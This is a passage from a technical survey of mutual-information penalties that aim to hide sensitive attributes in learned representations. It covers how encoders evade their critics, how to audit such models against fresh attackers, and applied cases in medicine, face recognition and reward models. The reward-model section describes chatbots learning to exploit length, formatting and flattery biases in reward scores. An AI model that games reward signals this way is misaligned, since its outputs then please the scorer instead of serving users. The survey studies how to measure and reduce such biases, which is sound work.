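They then trained a separate speaker verification system on the encoder's output to judge whether two recordings are of the same person. They tested it on 29 speakers who were new to both the encoder and the verification system. Its equal error rate is the error at the setting where false matches and false rejections are equally common. Chance is 50%, and a lower rate means less privacy. The rate was 5.7% on ordinary audio features, 23.1% with the encoder trained without the penalty and 19.6% with the encoder trained with the heaviest penalty, so the attack was slightly more effective with the heaviest penalty than with none.

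This comparison is less clean than the one on tweets, because the attacker's network and task both differ from the critic's. The encoder may have hidden the 251 speakers from classifiers like the critic, but the result shows that hiding a fixed list of people need not hide anyone else. Srivastava and colleagues suggest several possible causes, including that the critic was too small, that there were too few training speakers, and that the critic was not trained on verification. Most of the privacy gain in the experiment came from ordinary training for speech recognition, which had already raised the error rate from 5.7% to 23.1%.

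Later work has not strengthened the case for the approach much. *Anonymizing Speech* (2023) notes that researchers had tried adversarial training on speech recognisers many times, and describes the benefit in one 2019 study as a very small improvement in privacy with a small loss in recognition accuracy.

### Evidence on MINE and CLUB

Apart from PASS and the method of Moyer and colleagues, every method attacked so far used adversarial training. Those results apply only by analogy to MINE, which is also a lower bound, and more loosely to vCLUB, which can err in either direction. There are fewer direct tests of these two penalties.

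*Scalable Infomin Learning* tested vCLUB and a close variant of MINE that trains a classifier to tell real pairs from shuffled ones. One test used photographs of neutral or smiling faces, and the aim was a representation that kept everything except the expression. Without a penalty, a new classifier could identify the expression 91% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. Its accuracy was 76% with the MINE variant, 73% with an ordinary adversarial predictor and 68% with vCLUB. Like the adversarial predictor, both estimators removed only part of the leak.

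As in their tests on census records and shapes, Chen and colleagues limited each critic's training time, but a good representation did not require all of the remaining leak. Their own penalty, which replaces the critic's training with a direct calculation on random projections of Z, reduced the attacker's accuracy to 51% with less computation per step. Reconstruction error on the photographs was only slightly higher, at 2.15 compared with 1.99 for the MINE variant and 2.02 for vCLUB.

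Colombo, Clavel and Piantanida (2021), in *A Novel Estimator of Mutual Information for Learning to Disentangle Textual Representations*, tested the sampled version of vCLUB on the tweets that Elazar and Goldberg had used in their race experiments. They found no useful compromise between light and heavy penalties. A light penalty barely affected the main task, but a retrained classifier could still predict race with about 60% accuracy. A heavy penalty lowered that accuracy to about 50% but left few of the features that the main task needed.

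Their replacement adds a correction for the error in the learned distribution. It would be a true upper bound with the exact correction, but they have to estimate the correction with another critic, so they call the result a surrogate. It reduced the attacker to chance, and accuracy on the main task dropped by 5%. The larger drop under vCLUB was therefore avoidable, at least against this attacker.

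The vCLUB result at heavy weights is one of the few in which a learned penalty reduced a fresh attacker to chance, so vCLUB may not fail everywhere that adversarial training does. Neither paper compares the final MINE or vCLUB estimate with the attacker's result. Their experiments show that information can survive either penalty, but only the tests of adversarial classifiers on tweets and motion data measure the gap between the critic's result and what an attacker could recover.

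## How an encoder comes to fool its critic during training

Fresh attackers may outperform the critic even if the encoder hasn't adapted to it, because the encoder no longer changes while they train. To isolate the effect of adaptation, Esser, Haux and Ommer (2019), in *Unsupervised Robust Disentangling of Latent Characteristics for Image Synthesis*, trained two identical critics side by side and sent gradients to the encoder from only one of them. That critic detected almost no dependence, while the other still detected a lot.

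### Two critics and one gradient

Esser and colleagues built a system that draws a person from one picture in the pose of someone in another. It trains on pairs of pictures in which the person's appearance is the same. One encoder turns the first picture into an appearance code S, a second encoder turns the second picture into a pose code Z, and a decoder reconstructs the second picture from both codes. Because Z comes from the picture that the decoder has to reproduce, the easiest solution is to put everything into Z, including the person's appearance. Esser and colleagues therefore require the mutual information I(Z;S) to stay below a small limit.

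The first critic, T, learns to distinguish real pairs of pose and appearance codes from shuffled ones. For an optimal critic, the average of T over real pairs equals the mutual information, so this average serves as the estimate. The pose encoder uses T's gradient to lower the estimate. The second critic, T′, has the same architecture and objective and trains alongside T, but its gradient never reaches the encoder.

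When T's penalty was the only constraint on the pose code, T's estimate met a limit of 0.125, but T′ showed strong dependence. A separate decoder, trained to draw a picture from the pose code alone, reproduced the person's full appearance, so T′ was right. The two critics had the same capacity and number of training steps, so a shortage of either can't explain the difference. They differed in their random starting weights and in whether the encoder received their gradients.

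### How access to the gradient produces the gap

At each update, the encoder changes Z in the direction that lowers T's estimate fastest, given T's current weights. Information that T′ uses but T does not can remain in Z. T may learn to use some of that information at its next update, but the encoder's next gradient is then computed from T's new weights.

Such a change can be highly specific to T. Suppose Z has 10,000 components and T is a weighted sum of them, with every weight either +0.01 or −0.01. Shifting each component by 0.02 in the direction that lowers the sum reduces T's output by 2, enough to turn 88% confidence into 50%. If the weights of T′ have the same size but unrelated signs, the same shift typically changes its output by only 0.02. If 60% of the signs match those of T, the output falls by 0.4.

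Esser and colleagues describe this as an adversarial attack by the encoder, but it requires no intent and no representation of the critic inside the encoder. The encoder can lower the penalty in two ways. It can remove appearance from the pose code, which makes reconstruction worse, at least until the decoder learns to take appearance from the other code. It can also rearrange the same information so that T responds less to it, which harms reconstruction little because the decoder trains together with the encoder and can adjust to the new arrangement. Gradient descent follows the slope of the total loss, so it makes the second change when that gives the steeper descent.

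A second critic exposes only the rearrangements that fool the first critic but not the second. Two logistic regressions trained on the same batches would reach nearly the same weights from any starting point, so their estimates would agree even if both were wrong. Neither would detect the xor leak, for example. Close agreement between T and T′ is therefore much weaker evidence than a large disagreement.

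### Adding noise when the critics disagree

If the encoder were also trained against T′, it could adapt to T′ in the same way. Esser and colleagues instead use T′ to control a different penalty. They produce Z by adding Gaussian noise with a variance of 1 to each component of the encoder's output, and penalise the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the resulting distribution from a standard Gaussian. With this fixed noise, the divergence is half the squared length of the encoder's output. Lowering it shrinks the output relative to the noise, which limits how much information Z can carry about anything.

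That includes pose, so a heavy noise penalty gives blurry pictures. Its weight γ should rise only when T is unreliable, and after every training step the system sets

γ ← max( 0, γ + 0.01 · (Î_T′ − Î_T − 0.01) )

The weight γ rises when the estimate from T′ exceeds the estimate from T by more than 0.01, and otherwise drifts back towards zero. With a gap of 1 nat, γ climbs from 0 to 1 in about 100 steps, but once the gap has closed, it takes 10,000 of the 100,000 training steps to come back down. T still supplies its own gradient, through a penalty whose multiplier rises while T's estimate is above the limit.

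With γ fixed at 1 rather than adjusted, the system did better than with T alone but still failed to transfer appearance between people. Without the small offset inside the brackets, the noise penalty dominated and the pose codes lost detail.

To measure how well the generated pictures preserved appearance, Esser and colleagues gave them to a separate network that re-identifies people. The scores below are that network's mean average precision in percent, which is higher when it ranks pictures of the right person nearer the top. The pose and appearance pictures show the same person in reconstruction and different people in transfer.

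| Pictures | Version | Reconstruction | Transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market-1501 | T only | 34.8 | 6.6 |
| Market-1501 | T with adaptive noise | 30.2 | 25.4 |
| DeepFashion | T only | 37.4 | 10.5 |
| DeepFashion | T with adaptive noise | 52.9 | 47.1 |

On Market-1501, the version with T alone lost 81% of its score when the pose came from someone else, because it had been taking the person's appearance from the pose code. The version with adaptive noise lost 16%. Both versions were about equally accurate on pose, with an average error of 25.3% of the image width for T alone and 24.7% with the noise.

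These scores depend on what the decoder uses. Appearance information that remains in the pose code but does not affect the picture would not lower them, though a newly trained attacker might still find it.

T′ cannot provide an independent estimate of the leak, because it influences training. The encoder never receives a gradient from T′, but T′ affects γ at every step, and γ affects the encoder. If the encoder happens upon a code that neither critic can detect, the gap closes, γ drifts down, and nothing in the training pushes the encoder away from that code. This feedback is far weaker than a gradient, since it is one number per step and doesn't indicate how to change Z. A developer who wants an independent estimate still needs a third critic that had no part in training.

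### A controller from 2026

Eid, Slim and colleagues (2026) adjust a penalty in a similar way in *Privacy-Preserving Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding with In-Loop Concept Erasure*. Their system transmits learned features of a photograph instead of the photograph itself. In one experiment, the receiver should be able to tell whether a person is smiling, but not the person's sex. After each pass through the data, they measure how accurately an attacker guesses sex on held-out photographs and compare this with the accuracy of guessing from the smile label alone. If the attacker's accuracy is higher by more than a set margin, they increase the weight of the privacy penalty.

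As with T′, this measurement sends no gradient to the encoder. But the attackers appear to be the same ones that train the encoder through other terms in the loss, so the encoder can adapt to them. Held-out photographs protect the measurement from overfitting but do not prevent that adaptation.

Eid and colleagues then attacked the finished system with a wider and deeper network, trained for ten times as many passes at four learning rates. It identified sex 53.5% of the time, compared with 55.2% for their standard attacker, so in this case a stronger attack found no hidden leak. But there was little to find, since attackers reached only 56.9% on a system with no privacy mechanism, and varying the penalty's weight twentyfold changed their accuracy by 0.7 points.

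The attacks also scored low partly because they were weaker than they could have been. An attacker given only the system's prediction of whether the person was smiling reached 57.4%. The system computes that prediction from the protected features, so the best possible attacker with access to those features must do at least as well. Both the standard attacker and the stronger one scored below 57.4%.

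In the same experiments, a gradient reversal layer meant to protect privacy did worse than no protection. With it, a new attacker identified sex 70.6% of the time, far more often than without it. When the task was to hide which of ten groups of similar-sounding voices a speaker belonged to, the attacker succeeded 28.3% of the time with gradient reversal and 23.3% without. Eid and colleagues don't explain this. One possible reason is that gradient reversal rewards the encoder for making the critic confidently wrong, which requires Z to depend on S. Maximum-entropy training removes that reward, and attackers then identified sex 57.0% of the time, about as often as with no protection.

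### Finding the cause of a gap

If a fresh attacker beats the critic, three tests on the frozen encoder can narrow down the reason:

1. Continue training the old critic from its current weights. If its estimate rises to match the attacker's, the critic was lagging behind a moving encoder.
2. Train the same architecture again from several sets of random starting weights. If these critics find more than the old one did after its extra training, the old critic was stuck at a poor optimum.
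3. Train a larger or different architecture. If only this one finds more, the original critic lacked the capacity to detect the leak.

All three need the same training examples, the same held-out examples and the same scaling of Z. Otherwise a rise in the estimate could come from extra data or easier inputs.

In the earlier examples, if the critic is logistic regression, the first test would expose the leak in the ±0.001 component, but only the third would expose the xor leak. The second test matters for critics with hidden layers. Many of these use units that output zero whenever their input is negative, and a unit that outputs zero for every example receives no gradient and stops learning. An encoder could shift Z so that much of the old critic becomes inactive in this way, and new starting weights would make the critic active again.

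Published attacks rarely show which of the three causes was responsible. Elazar and Goldberg's attacker on tweets had the same architecture as the critic, which rules out capacity but not lag or a poor optimum. Srivastava and colleagues kept training their speaker critic on the frozen encoder, and it still identified very few speakers, so lag was not the main problem. Chen and colleagues trained a new motion-sensor attacker, which may also have been larger than the critics it beat.

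In *Age Predictors Through the Lens of Generalization, Bias Mitigation, and Interpretability* (2026), the critic's predictions of the unwanted attributes became less accurate during training, but a new logistic regression still recovered considerable information about them. The paper mentions limited critic capacity as a possible cause, but it is more likely that the critic lagged behind the encoder or settled at a poor optimum, since almost any neural critic can represent a logistic regression.

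Each cause has a possible repair: more critic updates per encoder update, periodic restarts or several critics at once, or a larger critic. But each repair requires retraining the encoder, which will adapt to the new critic as it did to the old one. In Elazar and Goldberg's experiments, larger critics sometimes reduced the leak and sometimes increased it, so the repaired system must also be tested with a new attack.

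### Penalising one quantity and using another

Even an accurate estimate can mislead if the penalty applies to one vector and people use another. This happens in variational autoencoders, whose encoders output a mean and a noise level for each component of the code. Training adds the noise to the mean and penalizes the resulting sample, but downstream tasks generally use the mean itself, as Bonheme and Grzes (2023) note in *Be More Active!*.

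In disentanglement the aim is often to make all the components of a code independent of each other, and the usual measure is *total correlation*:

TC(Z) = KL( p(z) ‖ p(z₁) p(z₂) … p(z_d) )

Total correlation is zero exactly when the components are independent, and with two components it equals their mutual information. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, trained more than 12,000 models with six methods on seven datasets. As they increased the penalties, the total correlation of the encoder's samples generally fell, but the total correlation of its means generally rose. The exception was DIP-VAE-I, which penalises correlations between the means directly.

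This can happen without a critic. FactorVAE, one of the six methods, uses a critic to estimate total correlation, but β-VAE and β-TCVAE have none and showed the rise more strongly. According to *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), a longer version of the study, the measurement fits a single Gaussian to the codes of 10,000 images and computes that Gaussian's total correlation. This captures only linear correlation, so the low values for the samples don't prove independence, but the rise for the means does reflect real dependence.

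Noise explains the mismatch between the total correlation of the means and that of the samples. *Revisiting Factorizing Aggregated Posterior in Learning Disentangled Representations* (Cheng, Li and colleagues, 2020) proves that, for Gaussian means and noise levels within fixed limits, the total correlation of the samples stays below a fixed bound however high that of the means becomes. In the paper's example, the first mean has a variance of 1 and the second is one tenth of the first, so each determines the other and their total correlation is infinite. The encoder adds noise with a variance of 0.01 to the first and 1 to the second. The second component is then almost entirely noise, and the total correlation of the samples is about 0.005 nats. A penalty on the samples would have almost nothing left to remove, even though the means still determine each other.

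Their remedy adds a penalty that keeps the noise small, so that the samples resemble the means and a low total correlation in one implies a low total correlation in the other. Esser and colleagues' remedy relies on large noise. The two are compatible as long as the noise stays in the code that people use. If a developer trains with noise and then releases the means, the limit set by the noise no longer applies.

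The same mismatch can hide a label. *Unifying Latent Collapse Metrics* (Clapham, Bonheme and Grzes, 2026) studied components that standard tests classify as "collapsed", or unused, because their means hardly vary. Some of the models received a toy's category along with its picture. In those models, a classifier using only the means of the collapsed components, after each component was rescaled, identified the category 87.5% of the time. Using samples instead, it was right 20.1% of the time, about the same as guessing. The means for different categories were about 0.01 apart, while the noise had a standard deviation of about 1.

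These models had no penalty for encoding the category, and their encoders received it as an input, so the result doesn't show a mutual information penalty failing. But the result doesn't depend entirely on that input. In a 128-component model that received no labels, the means of the 118 collapsed components still predicted which of three shapes a picture contained with 53.7% accuracy, compared with 33.3% for guessing.

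Releasing samples instead of means keeps the noise, but it protects less if an attacker can get the same picture encoded many times. Averaging 10,000 independent samples reduces the noise's standard deviation from 1 to 0.01, about the size of the differences it was hiding.

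## What reports from applied systems show

Researchers who set out to test a penalty ran most of the attacks so far. Developers who add a penalty to a working system usually have another goal, such as a fairer diagnosis or a better chatbot, and measure that instead. Of the six systems below, three were judged mainly by their predictions or their own estimates, and three were tested with a new attack after training.

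### Choosing a model by its own estimate

In their 2020 work on image classifiers, Ragonesi and colleagues gave a further reason for preferring MINE to an adversarial classifier. They said that MINE does not compete with the encoder, so they could train it to convergence at every step, whereas a fully trained adversarial classifier would leave the encoder with gradients close to zero. But MINE does compete with the encoder in their objective, because the encoder minimises the same quantity that MINE maximises.

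They also used MINE's estimate to choose among models, and the models with the lowest estimates did best on data without the bias. This supports using MINE to rank models, but it doesn't show how much information about the attribute the chosen model still encoded, because a ranking can be right even if every estimate is far too low.

### Fairness scores in glaucoma detection

Elhabebe and colleagues penalised information about race, gender, ethnicity and language in the features of retinal images. They rejected MINE because it gives a lower bound on mutual information, and compared CLUB with their own estimator, which uses learned reference vectors. They kept the rest of the system the same, including the adversarial classifiers and the clinical notes that a language model had rewritten to remove or randomise demographic details.

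They judged the two estimators by the system's predictions. The *parity gap* is the difference between groups in how often the system predicts glaucoma, and the *odds gap* is the difference between groups in its true-positive or false-positive rates. AUC is the chance, in percent, that the system ranks a random patient with glaucoma above a random patient without it. The gaps are in percentage points and averaged over the four attributes, with standard deviations over three training runs.

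| Mutual information penalty | Parity gap | Odds gap | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.0 ± 2.3 | 14.1 ± 2.7 | 75.0 ± 0.8 |
| CLUB | 8.2 ± 4.0 | 11.8 ± 6.5 | 73.1 ± 1.2 |
| Reference vectors | 5.1 ± 1.2 | 8.7 ± 2.4 | 74.0 ± 3.0 |

Elhabebe and colleagues conclude that their estimator is more effective and stable than CLUB. With three runs each, though, the difference in parity gap is only about 1.3 standard errors, and the difference in odds gap is less than one. CLUB did not reduce the parity gap compared with training without a mutual information penalty. One possible reason is that it reused the adversarial classifiers as its learned distribution, so it could not detect anything those classifiers missed.

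The results also depend heavily on the penalty's weight. With the reference vectors, the parity gap was 7.7 points at a weight of 0.1, 10.7 at 0.5, 5.1 at 1, 6.9 at 2 and 10.3 at 10. Only the weights of 1 and 2 gave a smaller gap than training without the penalty. If the parity gap tracked the information in the features, it should have fallen more steadily as the weight rose.

The full system still improved considerably on the original model, CLIP. The parity gap for race fell from 9.7 to 3.2 points and AUC rose from 68.4 to 74.0, although the gap for ethnicity rose from 5.3 to 7.3. The fairer predictions for race may benefit patients whatever the features contain, but a parity gap is only weak evidence of what they contain. For a two-valued attribute that splits the data evenly, a gap of 8.2 points implies at least 0.0034 nats of information, and a gap of 5.1 points at least 0.0013. The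 gap sets no maximum, because a feature could record a patient's race exactly without changing the gap if the glaucoma decision ignored that feature.

On a second dataset, from Egypt, the parity gap between age groups was 1.9 points, compared with 4.2 for CLIP, although the mutual information penalty had never covered age. The rewritten notes did vary age, however. AUC was also lower, at 71.7 compared with 75.1 for CLIP. A smaller gap can therefore appear without any penalty on the attribute, and alongside less accurate predictions.

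Elhabebe and colleagues also report "linear probing" results, a term that often means testing what a representation encodes about an attribute. Their linear classifier predicts glaucoma, so its accuracy doesn't show whether the features reveal race.

### Length, flattery and formatting in reward models

Reward models tend to score long answers higher, and a chatbot trained on those scores may learn to pad its answers. Li and colleagues used CLUB to reduce this bias. For each pair of answers, a two-layer classifier takes the difference between the reward model's hidden states and predicts which answer is longer. They compute the CLUB estimate from these predictions.

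On one benchmark, the correlation between an answer's score and its length fell from 0.533 to 0.468. If scores and lengths were jointly Gaussian, their mutual information would have fallen by about a quarter, from 0.17 to 0.12 nats. The reward model computes its score from the hidden states, so they must still contain information about length. Some of the remaining correlation may be legitimate, since a longer answer can also be a better one.

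Li and colleagues then trained chatbots with the new reward model. Llama 3.1 8B's average score on nine benchmarks rose from 62.8 to 66.2, compared with 63.9 for the best alternative. More than three quarters of that gain came from a single quiz benchmark, TriviaQA, where the score rose from 32.6 to 55.9. The average on the other eight rose by 0.9 points. The chatbot's answers to a separate set of prompts also became shorter, averaging 679 tokens instead of 754.

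The penalty had a much clearer effect on formatting. Li and colleagues added training examples that falsely labelled responses in bold type or list form as better. An ordinary reward model then preferred bold text 89.0% of the time and lists 92.5% of the time. With the penalty, the figures fell to 51.2% and 52.0%, close to the ideal of 50%. In another test, they added the phrase "Yes, you are right" to many training answers, usually the preferred ones. When the phrase later appeared in the worse answer, the ordinary model still chose the better one 79.7% of the time under the heaviest contamination, compared with 86.2% for the penalised model.

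These tests suit a reward model because chatbot training uses only its score. Information about length that stays in the hidden states without affecting the score does little harm. However, the tests cannot show that the hidden states have lost this information. Checking that would require training a new classifier to predict length from the hidden states.

### A proof that covers only the true distribution

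Li and colleagues rely on theory to claim that their penalty limits mutual information. In their appendix, they try to prove that CLUB is an upper bound for any learned distribution q. They establish the bound for the true conditional distribution p, as "CLUB" does, and then replace p with q, arguing that the two versions differ by an average of Kullback–Leibler divergences.

The last step fails. For a label b and hidden states H, the difference is

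CLUB − vCLUB = E_P[ log ( p(b|H) / q(b|H) ) ] − E_Q[ log ( p(b|H) / q(b|H) ) ]

The first term is an average of such divergences, but the second is an average over shuffled pairs and can be positive or negative. Even if the whole difference were never negative, that would only show that vCLUB is at or below the true CLUB, not that it is above the mutual information. Pengyu Cheng, an author of the reward-model paper, is also the first author of "CLUB", which warns that vCLUB loses the upper-bound guarantee.

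The method differs from the theory in two smaller ways. The argument concerns the hidden states of both answers, but the classifier receives only the difference between them. If one component of the hidden state were 1 for answers of medium length and 0 for very short or very long ones, each hidden state would contain information about length, but the difference might not reveal which answer was longer. This matters little for the preference if the scoring layer is linear, because the preference then depends only on the difference. The printed loss also has a minus sign that would make training raise the CLUB estimate. This is probably a misprint, since the preference for length and formatting fell.

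### An age predictor whose critic was wrong

*Age Predictors Through the Lens of Generalization, Bias Mitigation, and Interpretability* describes a network that predicts a mouse's age from its gene activity. A new logistic regression recovered attributes, including the tissue and the sequencing platform, that the critic could no longer predict well. With the penalty, the critic's loss rose and then levelled off, which the paper's results section cites as a sign that the encoder "successfully suppresses" the information.

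The regression's accuracy mostly fell as the penalty's weight rose, though not at every step, so the penalty had some effect. But the critic's loss had suggested that the penalty removed much more of the information.

To explain the leak, the paper cites the theorem behind gradient reversal, but that theorem limits the error in predicting age and does not cover what a separate classifier can learn about the attributes. The paper also mentions that some of the attributes may be correlated with age, which is more relevant because a representation that predicts age cannot lose all information about those attributes. Testing an attacker that is given only the predicted age would show how much of the leak comes from this correlation.

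The practical benefit was modest. With the penalty, the average error in predicted age varied less across held-out datasets. In some settings, however, networks trained without a penalty were also fairly consistent, so this consistency does not measure how much information the penalty removed.

### Face templates under four kinds of attack

A face recognition system stores a *template* for each person, a vector that it compares with new photographs. *TEMPER* (Öztürk, Krivokuća Hahn and colleagues, 2026) transforms these templates to hide either gender or ethnicity. Its penalty pushes an auxiliary classifier towards maximum uncertainty, as Roy and Boddeti's method does, rather than estimating mutual information.

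Leakage was measured as the highest accuracy, averaged equally over the groups, among four attackers trained on the finished templates: a neural network, logistic regression, a nearest-neighbour method and a support vector classifier. On untreated templates, the best attacker identified gender 96.0% of the time. After the transformation held leakage to at most 52.5%, the system still recognised 82.4% of matching pairs when allowed one false match per thousand. The untreated system recognised 97.6%, and the best earlier method recognised 76.7% at the same limit on leakage.

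Because an attacker's loss gives only a lower bound on mutual information, Öztürk and colleagues conclude that an attacker at chance "is not evidence of removal". For example, in one of their variants, the training classifier identified gender with at most 51.8% accuracy, while a separate attacker network reached at least 62.2%. These accuracies imply at least 0.0006 and 0.03 nats of mutual information, respectively. However, the classifier received noisy samples of the template while the attacker received the means, so the samples may have contained as little information about gender as the classifier's accuracy suggested.

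A similar problem appeared without that mismatch when Öztürk and colleagues applied the penalty directly to the templates, started the transformation from random weights and left out two components that normally stabilise training. The penalty raised leakage from 66.3% to 71.8%. Testing with logistic regression alone would have made the penalty look successful, because it identified gender only 52.8% of the time.

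The difference between attackers was even larger for LEACE, which has no critic and uses a formula to remove everything a linear classifier could exploit. After LEACE, logistic regression was right 48.0% of the time and a neural network 96.0%. The neural network had scored 95.8% before, so LEACE had removed almost none of the information the network used. A linear critic could not detect this leak or the xor leak, but this one occurred in data from real faces.

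The attackers' training data mattered too. Öztürk and colleagues trained their main attackers on one collection of faces and tested them on others. When they instead trained attackers on half of the test subjects and attacked the other half, accuracy on gender rose from 51.7% to 53.6% for one version of the system, while another version stayed within the 52.5% limit. The effect on ethnicity was much larger, with accuracy rising from 36.2% to 53.4% for one version. Guessing among the four ethnic groups gives 25%, and the researchers had defined 27.5% as close to chance. Accuracy exceeded that level for every version they tested.

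No penalty could remove the information about gender from a template that always determined a person's identity, because identity determines gender. In a balanced population, such a template would carry the full 0.693 nats about gender. An attacker with a labelled template of the same person could look up that person's gender, so Öztürk and colleagues test only on people whom the attacker has not seen. Their near-chance results mean that the attackers could not generalise to new people, which is valuable protection but compatible with high mutual information.

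### Race in vectors from clinical notes

In *Vectors Are Not Neutral*, Liu, Qu and colleagues (2026) examined a language model that summarises hospital notes. Such a system may store vectors computed from the notes for searching or monitoring, and staff who cannot read the notes may have access to the vectors. Liu and colleagues tested two vectors: the model's hidden state at the last token of the prompt, and the average of its hidden states over the whole prompt. They trained the model to hide the patient's recorded race, using a linear critic and gradient reversal on the last-token vector only.

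After training, they fitted a logistic regression and a two-layer network to 20,000 vectors and tested them on 2,500 more. The data were balanced over five racial groups, so guessing gives 20% accuracy. The last column of the table is ROUGE-L, which measures how closely the model's summary matches the original one.

| Vector | Penalty weight | Training steps | Logistic regression, % | Two-layer network, % | ROUGE-L |
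|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last token | None | 2,000 | 23.0 | 21.9 | 14.9 |
| Last token | 0.02 | 1,200 | 20.3 | 20.6 | 14.5 |
| Last token | 0.02 | 2,000 | 22.7 | 22.8 | 14.3 |
| Last token | 0.50 | 2,000 | 22.8 | 22.5 | 7.2 |
| Average | 0.02 | 1,200 | about 32 | 27–33 | 14.5 |

Liu and colleagues selected the version in the second row. Both attackers are close to chance, and the summaries are almost as good as without the penalty. But there was little information to remove. By Fano's inequality, 23.0% accuracy implies only about 0.003 nats of mutual information. The 95% intervals for the first two rows also overlap for both attackers.

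The improvement was also temporary. After 800 more steps with the same penalty, the attackers did about as well as they did on the model trained without it. Raising the penalty's weight 25-fold halved the quality of the summaries without reducing the leak. Liu and colleagues therefore recommend testing saved versions of the model during training and choosing one by a rule fixed in advance. Their rule used logistic regression on a validation set, so the two-layer network was the only attacker not used to choose the version.

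The average vector leaked far more, and 32% accuracy implies at least 0.04 nats. The penalty had targeted the other vector, but that does not fully explain the leak. When Liu and colleagues applied the penalty to the average vector, with a two-layer critic, logistic regression could still identify race 30.8% of the time on validation data in the best version.

The generated summaries also revealed race. An attacker who read them identified race correctly 29.9% of the time, compared with 29.8% for the summaries in the original records. The model writes from its hidden states for the whole prompt, so hiding race from anyone who reads one vector does not limit what the text reveals.

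### How often the estimator was also the evidence

| System | Penalty | Main improvement | Main evidence about the attribute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classifiers | MINE | Accuracy on data without the bias | MINE's own estimate and predictions |
| Glaucoma detection | Reference vectors, compared with CLUB | Smaller parity gap for race | Gaps in predictions |
| Reward models | vCLUB | Less preference for length and formatting | Scores and chatbot answers |
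| Mouse age | Adversarial classifier | More consistent errors | The critic, then a new logistic regression |
| Face templates | Maximum-entropy classifier | More matches recognised at low leakage | Four kinds of new attacker |
| Clinical notes | Gradient reversal | Near-chance attacks on one vector | Two kinds of new attacker |

In two of the six cases, the image classifiers and the age predictor, the network used to compute the penalty also provided evidence that the penalty had worked. Only the age-predictor study then checked that evidence with a new classifier, which contradicted it. The glaucoma and reward-model studies avoided this circularity by measuring predictions and scores. However, those can improve even if the encoder has not removed the attribute, because a later layer can learn to ignore it.

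All three systems tested against new attackers used adversarial classifiers. The reports on MINE and CLUB based their main results on predictions, scores or the estimate itself, so they add almost no evidence beyond the few direct attacks on either penalty.

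## How to audit a model trained with such a penalty

An auditor attacks the finished encoder by trying to predict S from Z, and reports how well the best attack does. If an attack predicts S for new people better than the base rates allow, Z contains information about S. If every attack fails, Z may contain no information about S or the attacks may be too weak, so failed attacks never set an upper limit on I(Z;S). They can still be informative if the auditor shows what size and type of leak the same attacks would have detected.

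1. Write down who might attack, which outputs they can see and what else they know.
2. Freeze the encoder, including any noise or rounding it applies in use.
3. Set aside people whose data played no part in training the encoder or its critic. Divide them into one group for training attackers, one for choosing among them and one for the final test.
4. Train attackers from several families until their loss on the second group stops falling.
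5. Repeat with different random seeds for the attackers and, if the budget allows, for the encoder.
6. Run the same attacks on planted leaks, on shuffled labels and on a model trained without the penalty.
7. Report the strongest attacker's accuracy and cross-entropy on the test group, with a confidence interval that allows for how it was chosen.

### Who sees what

The first step determines what the rest of the audit can detect. Politis and Pappas describe a split language model in which the user's device padded each batch with decoy rows so that the server could not tell which rows held real text. Attacks on the vectors sent to the server stayed within the limit set in advance. But during training the server also received gradients, and the gradient for every decoy row was exactly zero. The gradients therefore revealed the real rows without error in all 4,096 batches inspected in each of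 nine runs. Attackers who used both the vectors and the gradients also exceeded the limit on recovering words.

An attacker who sees everything another attacker sees, plus more, can ignore the extra information and do at least as well. A successful attack therefore shows that any attacker with additional information could also succeed, but a failed attack doesn't show that such an attacker would fail.

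The attacker's prior knowledge matters as much. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the task label W and the sensitive attribute are independent fair bits and the released value is their XOR. This value is independent of the sensitive attribute, but it reveals the attribute to anyone who knows W.

They found a milder version in chest X-rays, where the task was to detect a collapsed lung and the attribute to hide was whether the patient had a chest tube. About 88% of the images with a tube also showed a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of those without, so an attacker who knew only the diagnosis would achieve an AUC of about 89%. After LEACE, the formula-based method that removes what a linear classifier can exploit, an attack on the image vectors had a lower AUC than this. Among images with the same diagnosis, however, an attacker could still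 detect the tubes. An auditor who looked only at the overall AUC might miss this and conclude that the vectors revealed nothing beyond the diagnosis. The overall AUC can easily hide such a leak because only about a fifth of the comparisons behind it are between images with the same diagnosis. An auditor can avoid this problem by repeating the attack separately for each value of the task label.

The auditor also needs to choose carefully which attributes to test. Song and Shmatikov point out that a model can learn to distinguish sensitive attributes that never appeared in its training data, and no penalty can target an unlabelled attribute.

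### Keeping the data apart

Some audits are guaranteed to succeed. For example, LEACE gives the two groups the same average vector on the data used to fit it. A logistic regression fully trained and tested on those data must then give everyone the same score, so its AUC is exactly 50%. He et al. note that this result provides no evidence about new data. A learned penalty doesn't guarantee an exact result, but its encoder and critic have also adapted to their training examples.

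He and colleagues train the attackers on different patients from those used to fit the defence, the method that hides the attribute, and test them on patients that neither has seen. They split the data by patient, so no patient's images appear on both sides of a split, and hold out a fifth of the patients for testing. Of the rest, 80% are used for the defence and 20% for the attackers, with a tenth of each share reserved for validation.

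### Several families of attacker

*Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti, 2026) finds that existing methods for removing an attribute from finished representations remain vulnerable to nonlinear attackers, so testing with a linear attacker alone is not enough. A single nonlinear attacker may not be enough either, because the strongest one can differ between datasets. In one test on tweets in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026), a four-layer network predicted the hidden attribute with 52.9% accuracy, a support vector machine with 56.0% and a nearest-neighbour method with 57.3%, compared with 50.1% for guessing. If the classes are treated as balanced, the network's result implies at least 0.0017 nats of mutual information and the nearest-neighbour result at least 0.011, about six times as much. On another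 set of tweets, the network scored highest of the three.

Which family of attackers extracts the most information depends partly on how the encoder was trained. In *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020) trained representations against one of three critics, which were a method that predicts from a vote among nearby training examples, a two-layer network and a three-layer network. They then attacked each representation with all three, using standard datasets on income, credit and health. Each attacker usually extracted the least from representations trained against its own family. In one case, features trained against the voting method looked evenly mixed when plotted, yet a two-layer network predicted the sensitive attribute with an AUC of 85.7%. An audit should therefore include at least one attacker that is very different from the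 critic.

### Adapting the attack to the defence

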